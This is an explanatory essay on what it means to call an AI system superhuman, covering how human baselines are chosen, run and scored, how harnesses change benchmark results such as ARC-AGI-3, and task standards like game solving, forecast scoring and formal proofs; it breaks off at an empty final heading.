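# Judging AI systems superhuman without human baselines for every task

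## What does "superhuman" claim, and about which people and tasks?

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system superhuman when it does something better than humans do. The clearest cases come from board games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no unaided human now has a realistic chance against the best chess programs. Since then, researchers, companies and journalists have applied the word to systems that read X-rays, sit law exams, argue with strangers and write software. Some also apply it to a system's abilities as a whole, a broader idea that has its own name, superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in "practically every field", from social skills to scientific creativity.

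It is easy to settle whether a system is superhuman at chess. The rules determine who wins, humans and programs play the same game, and players already have ratings. An average serious player is rated about 1,500, the best human about 2,840, and the best programs around 3,700. Most other activities lack at least one of these features, and the word "superhuman" is vague when applied to them. The claim becomes testable once it specifies which group of people the system outperforms, on which task or set of tasks, and under which conditions of time, cost, tools and number of attempts.

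A task is a piece of work whose result someone can compare with other results, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a finished game. Performance is how good those results are on some scale, such as the share of correct answers or a panel's marks. The reference group is the people the system is said to beat, and a human baseline is a measurement of how well such a group does on the same task.

People often confuse the ground truth with the answer key. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. The answer key is the list of recorded answers used to mark the system. People usually write the key, and they make mistakes, so a system can lose marks for correct answers. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of the MMLU, a hard quiz across many subjects. Experts reportedly score 90% on it in their own fields and non-specialists 35%,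 but the questions contain so many errors that a perfect score may be impossible.

### Which people

In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. A later paper, which One Useful Thing summarises, put the model in the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The paper's two figures differ only in the group GPT-4 is compared with.

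Claims that a system is "superhuman" vary in strength. The weakest is that it outperforms the average person. Stronger claims are that it outperforms the average expert or all but the very best performers, and the strongest is that it outperforms everyone. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its original study. It also outperforms 99% of humanity, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, but that comparison is of no use to a hospital. If a single gifted radiologist still outperformed CheXNet, or had done so before she retired, people could reasonably disagree on whether to call it superhuman. Keep the Future Human, an online essay on AI policy, goes further and argues that people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no single "human level".

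The best-known attempt to divide this axis into steps is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scheme has five grades of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. For English writing, the skilled adults would be only those who are literate and fluent in English. The scheme also grades generality, separating systems for one clearly scoped task from systems that cover a wide range. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, counts as superhuman and narrow. A system both superhuman and general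 would be an artificial superintelligence.

A researcher can estimate the 90th percentile from a decent sample of people, but the top grade requires outperforming "100% of humans", including everyone outside the sample. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal that divides cognition into ten faculties. They argue that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

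Burnell and colleagues also chose different people. For every task, their reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both choices are defensible, but they can give opposite impressions of the same system. A programming assistant that is mediocre compared with programmers ranks near the top of a sample of adults, most of whom cannot program at all.

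Definitions of superintelligence also differ on whether a system must outperform individuals or groups. Bostrom compared it with the best individual human. He considered whether companies or the scientific community might already be superintelligences and decided that they were not. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, uses groups as the comparison instead. It defines superintelligence as reliably outperforming hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Each group would be about the size of a research field or a large corporation.

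In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed terms that specify how many people an AI is compared with and how long they have. He defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at exam problem sets and short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making scientific discoveries. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean something like a (*t*, *n*)-AGI with *t* = 1 year and *n* = 8 billion.

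That is a far higher bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years is 200,000 person-years, while everyone alive working for one year is 8 billion, or forty thousand times as much. The comparison is rough, because labour does not add up so neatly and most of the 8 billion are not experts in the problem. The notation is useful for showing that a system can be superhuman at short tasks and nowhere near it at long ones. Ngo expected that the first systems to reach 100*t* would be far better than any human at tasks that take only *t*. But neither of the two large teams will ever be tested, so a claim that a system has beaten one of them has to rest on something other than a direct comparison.

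### Under which conditions

A ranking by strength leaves out what the result cost, so a second axis, effort, runs from negligible expense, through roughly what a person would charge, to astronomical sums. The usual example dates from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy and that earlier language models had almost entirely failed. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced the scores in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power.

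On the expensive setting, o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times. It used about 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, on 100 puzzles, or about 57 million per puzzle. Early estimates put the cost near $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize later thought the cost might be closer to $30,000 a puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

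The average crowd worker solved about 64% of one public set of these puzzles and about 76% of another, easier one. o3's expensive run scored above both figures, while its cheap run scored above the first and roughly matched the second. Neither comparison is exact, because o3 was tested on a third set, which was not public. On strength, o3 therefore has a qualified claim to be superhuman compared with average crowd workers, though at hundreds of times their price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave first place on the public leaderboard to the cheap run, which had kept to the budget, and reported cost per task as a rough first measure of efficiency.

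Judgments about effort also go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or thirteenfold by another estimate. At a tenfold yearly fall, a puzzle that costs $3,000 to solve would cost $30 two years later.

It is also difficult to decide which tools the people in the comparison should have. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. Morris and colleagues left the question open, but suspected that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues limit their experts to the technology of 2010, because human performance rises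 as tools improve. In the extreme case, a team could build a superintelligence and give it the task. Each rule suits a different purpose. Equal tools help to isolate ability, realistic tools help a buyer decide whether to switch, and a fixed set of tools keeps the standard the same from year to year.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that the score then depends partly on the software around the model, much as a person seems cleverer with a calculator. They would measure speed separately from cognitive ability, whereas Genewein and colleagues include it in their definition, which requires the same work in a tenth of the time or less. Ngo's notation limits people's time but not the machine's computing, so o3's 1,024 attempts would not have counted against the model.

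### People as performers and people as judges

People can have two roles in an evaluation. Performers do the task, and the AI system has to beat their results. Judges decide how good each result is, whether a person or an AI system produced it. In chess, people are only performers, because the rules determine who wins. In a medical study that One Useful Thing describes, doctors had both roles. Actors playing 149 patients conversed by text with either one of 20 primary care doctors or a medical language model from Google. Doctors then rated the consultations, scoring the model higher on 28 of 32 characteristics and equal on the other four. The actors also judged the consultations and preferred the model on 24 of 26 scales.

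Weak judges harm a comparison more than weak performers, who only lower the bar and do little harm if everyone knows who they were. If a judge cannot tell a very good diagnosis from a good one, the better system gets no credit for the difference, and a system with a reassuring manner may be rated higher than it deserves. The medical study is decent evidence that doctors rated the model's consultations above those of the primary care doctors. It cannot show that patients would have recovered sooner, because the patients were actors who were not ill. Writing an answer key is also a form of judging, done in advance, and any errors in the key affect the score.

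A judge need not be able to do the task herself, since people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. But a system can pass the best performers in a field well before it passes the best judges, or the other way round, and calling it "superhuman" does not make clear which group it has passed.

### Which tasks

For a single task, a careful tester can say who the people were, what they had to work with and who marked the results. General claims are harder to specify. Bostrom wrote of "practically every field", Morris and colleagues referred to most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts such definitions by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything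 important that humans can do. A system that writes excellent contracts and cannot fix a sink may meet a definition limited to non-physical tasks but not one that covers everything humans can do.

Whoever claims that a system is superhuman usually also decides what the claim covers. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, definitions based on outperforming humans leave the claimant to choose the tests, the rule for combining results across tasks, and the condition for success. The result may be sound for the tasks in question, but the danger is that the same party sets the tests and decides whether the system has passed.

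A neutral examiner would still have no complete list of tasks to work from. Morris and colleagues said it was impossible to list everything a sufficiently general system could do. They did not propose a benchmark, but said a future one should keep adding new tasks. Some of those tasks would have no human baseline because no human can do them. For example, a system that decoded thoughts from brain signals would outperform all humans by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object to OpenAI's definition on similar grounds, since a tester would have to measure the system against an ever-growing set of tasks.

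A general claim is easier to refute than to confirm. Morris and colleagues say that to show a system has not reached a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming the claim has no natural stopping point, because there are always more tasks to test. They suggest treating a system as general once it passes the large majority of a broad benchmark, including newly added tasks, since they expect any remaining failures to be too odd to matter in practice. That may be right, but it is an assumption about tasks on which nobody has tested the system.

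Existing measurements fall well short of even that broad benchmark. Burnell and colleagues found that efforts to measure progress toward AGI do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking). Cognition is also only part of what people do for a living. Claiming that a system outperforms people at all human work would seem to require human baselines for every trade, and for both short and long jobs within each. No such set of baselines exists, nor does the list of tasks needed to start collecting it.

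## What does a human baseline measure?

A human baseline is the result of an experiment on people. Someone picks a population, recruits a sample from it, explains the task, pays the participants, limits their time and tools, marks their answers and combines the marks into one score. Each of these choices affects the score, sometimes by more than the difference between the human score and the AI system's.

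Researchers have often made the choices behind a human baseline carelessly or not reported them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines. It turns the framework into a checklist and applies it to 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure how people and systems differ, even though claims of "super-human" performance often rely on them.

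By 2023, language models had overtaken the human score on several popular tests of language understanding. Humans ranked eighth on the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and 30th on that of SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined where those human scores had come from and found no adequate grounds for calling the systems superhuman. They added that there were no grounds for claiming the opposite either, because nobody had run the comparison properly. The systems are now obsolete, but the mistakes are still worth knowing because they were made in measuring people.

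### Choosing and recruiting the people

The people in a human baseline have to match the claim. For a claim about adults in general, the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would do, while a test of laboratory knowledge usually needs specialists. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses members of the public, who get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goal of each game. According to ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 people took part in the human testing. They had no special training, but they weren't a random sample of adults, because they all had to be able to get to a test centre in San Francisco on a weekday and spend 90 minutes there for a fee.

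Screening narrows the group further. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, the organisers gave crowd workers a training round and admitted only those who scored at or above the median, so the published "human" score on those tasks comes from the better half of the applicants. ARC Prize threw out sessions in which people rushed through the games, and did not count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. Such rules are reasonable because a careless participant's results are poor evidence of human ability. But they also raise the baseline, and a reader who does not know about them will misjudge which people the system has beaten.

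"Expert" is an even looser label. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what AI developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. For an expert baseline, they want developers to report the number of participants, their exact fields, their education or professional experience, and how the testers recruited them. Developers must also disclose if all the experts came from one research group. McCaslin and colleagues would also like testers to calculate the sample size in advance from the size of the difference they hope to detect (a power calculation), since small samples have often made baselines noisy.

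### The best of *n* people

Small samples do the most damage when the claim is about the top of the human range. Rank everyone in a population by skill, and give each person a percentile *x* between 0 and 1. Now draw *n* people at random. Each of them falls at or below *x* with probability *x*, so all *n* do with probability *x*ⁿ. The best of them is above *x* with probability 1 − *x*ⁿ, and adding that up over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the best person's average percentile:

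1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

The best of ten random people is on average at about the 91st percentile. A tester needs at least 299 random people to have more than a 95% chance of including someone from the top 1%, because the chance of missing the top 1% entirely with *n* people is 0.99ⁿ.

| People drawn at random | Average percentile of the best | Percentile the best exceeds in 95% of samples | Chance of including anyone from the top 1% |
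|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 74.1 | 9.6% |
| 15 | 93.8 | 81.9 | 14.0% |
| 100 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 63.4% |
| 299 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 95.0% |

ARC-AGI-3 used ten people per task, which is a respectable number by the standards of the field. *Game2Player* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 287 video-game tasks, had 15 human players in all, and different people played different tasks.

The formula gives a rank but not the score at that rank. A sample of ten is enough in a field where the 99th-percentile person is barely better than the 91st, but it will miss the top performers in a field like research mathematics, where a few people are many times better than everyone else. We can't tell from the sample which kind of field it came from, because that depends on people who are not in it. A larger sample is not a practical solution, since a 95% chance of including one of the top one-in-a-million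 people would take about three million participants. Random sampling therefore can't practically show that a system is "better than every human". That claim is believable in fields like chess, where tournaments have already searched for the best players.

### Instructions, pay, time and tools

After recruiting people, the tester has to get their best work out of them. AI developers spend weeks doing the same with their models by trying different prompts and settings, a process they call elicitation. Human participants have often received less care. Crowd workers for ReCoRD, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those who did the six tasks run by the SuperGLUE organisers earned $23.75. For MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, the pay is unknown, and the human answers were wrong 18.2% of the time on questions with only two possible answers. Tedeschi and colleagues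 suspect that low pay made people perform worse. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with a better-paid group.

Bonuses can also encourage the wrong behavior. ARC Prize paid participants between $115 and $140 a session, plus $5 for every game they solved. To earn more bonuses, a few abandoned the hard games and rushed through as many easy ones as possible. Their sessions were the ones ARC Prize excluded.

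Time limits affect a baseline even when few people reach them. In ARC-AGI-3, the testers prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for a successful one. Most people who failed had plenty of time left, so their results reflect persistence as well as ability, and a larger bonus might have changed them. Workers on the first version of SQuAD were more rushed, as they were advised to answer five questions in two minutes.

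People and systems can also be tested under different time constraints. In *Game2Player*, people played in real time, while the models paused the game before every move. People succeeded at 51.8% of the tasks on their first attempt, which *Game2Player* treats as a reference for first-time play, not an upper bound. A model that scored 60% would have beaten newcomers who had to react in real time, which is a much smaller achievement than beating good players.

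Deciding which tools to allow is newly difficult because the most useful tool for many tasks is now an AI assistant. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example disclosure to show good practice, in which imaginary biologists may use the whole internet and some chemistry software but not AI assistance. With this ban, the baseline measures experts working without AI, which suits a question about what the system adds. Without it, the system alone is compared with a person using some other AI system, and the human score will rise whenever a better assistant comes out. Such a baseline needs a date and the name of the assistant, and it will soon be outdated. A ban is hard to enforce when people work from home, as the imaginary biologists did. ARC Prize avoided this problem by testing in person.

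### From answers to one number

Suppose that five people answer each question and each is right 80% of the time. Their average score is 80%. If the tester takes a majority vote on every question instead, and their errors are independent, the group is right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

so the same answers yield a baseline of 80% or 94%. Real people tend to stumble over the same questions, so the actual gain is smaller. Still, a majority vote measures a small committee and an average measures a typical member of it.

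The SuperGLUE leaderboard used majority votes to score humans on most tasks, but it averaged individual scores for Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SQuAD's first version took one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against the other workers' answers, so a disagreement over where a phrase ended could count as a human error. Tedeschi and colleagues think this probably understated human performance. The best systems outscored people by 8.3 points on that version and by 4.1 on SQuAD2.0, which used a majority vote. The two versions also have different questions, so the scoring method may explain only part of the difference.

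A worse problem was that people and systems mostly did not take the same test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the systems answered all the test questions, while people answered a random 100, about 3% of them. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3.1 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 95% and includes the system's score. Tedeschi and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer keys.

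ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead of correct answers. For each level, the scorer divides the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the system used, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the median player on 14 April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient run should not set the standard for everyone.

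If the second-best player needed 10 moves on a level and the median player needed 14, a system that also needed 14 would score 51% under the launch rule and 100% under the new one.

The median includes only the players who completed the level. If all ten finish, it is close to the middle of the group. If only five finish, the median finisher is the third best of the ten, who is on average at about the 73rd percentile. So the baseline is more demanding, relative to the public, on the levels that people find hard.

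Similarly, ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. ARC Prize left out games that didn't meet this threshold, and no one person had to solve every game. If every member of the public had a one-in-five chance of solving each game, an average of two people out of ten would solve it.

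### Who is the system in the comparison?

The AI system in a human baseline comparison needs to be defined as carefully as the people. A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, controls what it can remember between steps and carries out its moves. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built, so part of the higher score is due to the researchers' work. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. The researchers had developed their harness on a few of the public games, and ARC Prize took the uneven results as evidence that strategies people build into a harness do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

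Harnesses can also hold a model back. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted its model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale. The model's score was therefore either a little over a quarter or about four-fifths of the average tester's, depending on the harness.

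OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. Memory mattered more than thinking time, since Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard result.

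In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity on its measure of efficiency, which counts moves but not computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

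Which harness is fair depends on what the model is being compared with. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same interface. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to equal treatment, since the testers in San Francisco remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planning tools for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize interprets those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

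Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many news reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the benchmark. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### Above the baseline

Even when the comparison is fair and the system wins, the baseline is only one point on the test's scale, so it doesn't show how large the win is relative to the differences between people. On MultiRC, a test of questions about short passages, the best system in 2023 scored 89.6 and people scored 81.8. Those 7.8 points might be the difference between an average reader and a good one, or they might put the system above any living reader. The human score combines four people's answers into one, so it doesn't show how much readers usually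 differ.

Measuring a whole distribution of people helps to compare AI systems only until they outperform everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of their sample that a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, so a system might be at the 95th percentile in memory and the 40th in social cognition. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, it scores 100%, and a second system that is ten times better also scores 100%. Adding baselines for experts and teams extends the range, but systems that outperform all of those experts and teams would again get the same score.

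Test designers sometimes cap scores on purpose. Under its launch rules, ARC-AGI-3 gave no credit for beating the human baseline. It now gives a little on individual levels, for up to 1.15 times human efficiency, but the total score still cannot exceed 100%. ARC Prize reasons that a system might find a loophole that finishes a 20-move level in two moves, and that this one result would dominate the average for the whole game. The cap is sensible for judging whether a system has caught up with people, but it makes the score useless for judging how far ahead the system is.

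Raw move counts can still show improvement past the human level, so "51.7% fewer moves" is more informative than "99.9%". But it doesn't mean that Astra is twice as good as people at learning games. Each level requires some minimum number of moves, and where the median player is already close to that minimum, a brilliant system and a merely good one will have similar move counts. This limit comes from the game and doesn't depend on how people play it.

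### When there is no baseline

Human baselines are scarcer for longer tasks, largely because of cost. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a study in which 15 experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour. It would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses and cover a whole test of short questions. At the same rate, having 15 experts each spend a 160-hour working month on one task would cost $480,000 and provide a baseline for only that task. METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them, has measured human times for few of its longest tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

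The STREAM standard allows developers to report results without a human baseline. Two of its 28 reporting criteria apply in that case, and one of them is to explain why there is no baseline. McCaslin and colleagues expect two kinds of valid reason. A baseline may be infeasible because it would cost too much, break the law or endanger people, as when the task is to make a banned substance. Or it may be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or because weaker models have already scored far above experts. For full marks, the developer has to support the reason, for example with a rough cost estimate or legal advice.

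The other criterion asks for a different way to interpret the score. A score of 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge does not alone show whether the model is dangerous. A developer whose model is not among the most advanced can compare it with one that is. Other developers can ask experts which scores would worry them. In the standard's invented example, eight biosecurity experts go through three rounds of structured discussion and agree that 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher very concerning. The developer must also explain why the chosen reference point is useful and what the main uncertainties are.

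Both kinds of substitute have weaknesses. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks like a small step from the last and nobody notices that the absolute level has become alarming. The exemption for tasks on which models already beat experts relies on a baseline from an earlier study, so any problem with that study, such as bored participants or a different set of questions, affects every later report that cites it.

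STREAM grades only disclosure, so a developer can satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test if the report contains enough detail for an outsider to see that it is bad. Developers' reports do not yet meet even this modest standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found similar gaps in academic papers that use people as judges. It surveyed research from 2023 to 2025 on systems that write longer texts, and the papers often omitted important facts about their human evaluations. The survey gave credit for any information at all, so reporting is probably worse than it found.

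## Can good performance be defined without looking at how people perform?

For many tasks, a tester can score a result without knowing how well people do. The tester can check whether a proof is valid, whether a forecast of rain came true, or whether a chess game was won, lost or drawn. A rule that scores results in this way is a task standard. Task standards are attractive because human baselines are expensive and often badly run, and because they work for an AI system even if no human has ever tried the task. Some task standards also have a known best possible score, so a tester can work out how far a system falls short of it.

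### Optimal play

Solving a game means computing how to play it perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes three degrees of success. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play from the start. It is weakly solved when someone has also found a strategy that gets at least that result for either player, and strongly solved when the strategy covers every legal position. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, and a program that follows their solution cannot lose a fair game.

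Poker is harder because the players can't see each other's cards. A good player has to act somewhat randomly, since an opponent can take advantage of anything predictable. The natural measure of a player's quality is exploitability, which is how much more an ideal opponent would win on average against that player than against a perfect one.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so she wins on average

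0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 points a game

Always playing rock would earn her nothing, and always playing scissors would lose her 0.25 a game, so paper is her best reply and the first player's exploitability is 0.25. It falls to zero only if he chooses each option a third of the time.

Bowling and colleagues did the same for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 319 trillion decision points. Their program played against itself, tracked how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifted towards the actions that would have done better. After 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, it had produced a strategy called Cepheus. An ideal opponent can win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand from Cepheus.

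That isn't zero, so they needed a rule for when a strategy is close enough. They imagined an ideal opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Because of luck, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that many hands has a standard error of 5/√61,320,000, or 0.00064. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a threshold of about one thousandth of a big blind. Cepheus is just below it, and Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

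Measuring exploitability also revealed weaknesses that did not show up in ordinary matches. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but an ideal opponent could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. That is nearly five times the 50 thousandths that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker player.

| Program | Year | Loss to an ideal opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
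|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

(Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.)

The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did, although it was almost twice as exploitable. Someone who saw only the match results would have thought Hyperborean was the better program.

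A player that is hard to exploit may still not win by much. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player breaks even against everyone, including a child who always plays rock, while any attentive adult would soon beat that child every time. Cepheus still won heavily against people who played it online, because mistakes in poker lose chips even when the opponent isn't looking for them. It won 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the weakest fifth of regular players and 87 from the strongest fifth. But in a tournament full of weak players, a program designed to exploit them could do better.

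The standard also depends on complete rules and enough computing power. Chess has complete rules but is far too large for anyone to have solved, so nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. In games with three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, because two players can act in ways that hurt a third, however well the third plays.

### Forecasts

Nobody can mark a single probability right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have judged the chance correctly. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and the rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

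(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right disappears when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasts get the best average score. The forecaster can't change the second term. For a 70% event it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 100% scores 0.30.

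A score of 0.21 might therefore be perfect on one set of questions and poor on an easier set. Except in games of chance and textbook problems, nobody knows *q*, so nobody knows what the perfect score would have been. Meteorologists partly get around this by measuring skill, the improvement over a simple reference such as the long-run frequency of rain. Suppose half the events in a set have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. Overall, 70% of them happen, and a forecaster who says 70% every time scores 0.21. A forecaster who gives each event its true chance scores 0.17, which is 19% better. Her skill score shows that she knows something useful, but not whether more information would have improved her forecasts. With a satellite picture, an event that looked 50% likely might have become 95% likely.

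Forecasts also can't be scored for accuracy until their outcomes are known. Nobody can compute a Brier score for predictions about 2050 before 2050, but people can already check whether several such predictions are consistent with each other.

### Proofs and programs

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by permitted rules. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and nobody has to understand why the proof works. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results of this kind, including a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean, and a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups.

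Any proof the checker accepts gets a perfect score, however ugly it is. A failed attempt shows little, since the theorem may be false or just hard. The checker also can't verify that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. A small mistake in translating a famous conjecture can make it trivial, so a person still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

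Programmers more often run tests, which compare a program's outputs for some inputs with the right ones. Passing is weaker evidence than a proof because the tests cover only some inputs. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 2100. Tests can also reject good work, such as when they require an error message to have exact wording that wasn't in the instructions.

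In a few cases, mathematics also supplies the best possible score. Suppose a program has to sort five different numbers by comparing them in pairs. The numbers can be in any of 120 orders, and six comparisons, each with two possible results, can tell apart at most 2⁶ = 64 of them. So at least seven comparisons are necessary in the worst case, and known methods need no more than seven. Genewein and colleagues also mention faster AI-designed methods for multiplying matrices, but nobody knows the minimum number of steps this takes in general. Anyone can confirm that a new method is better than the old one, but not how much room for improvement is left.

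### The best that the evidence allows

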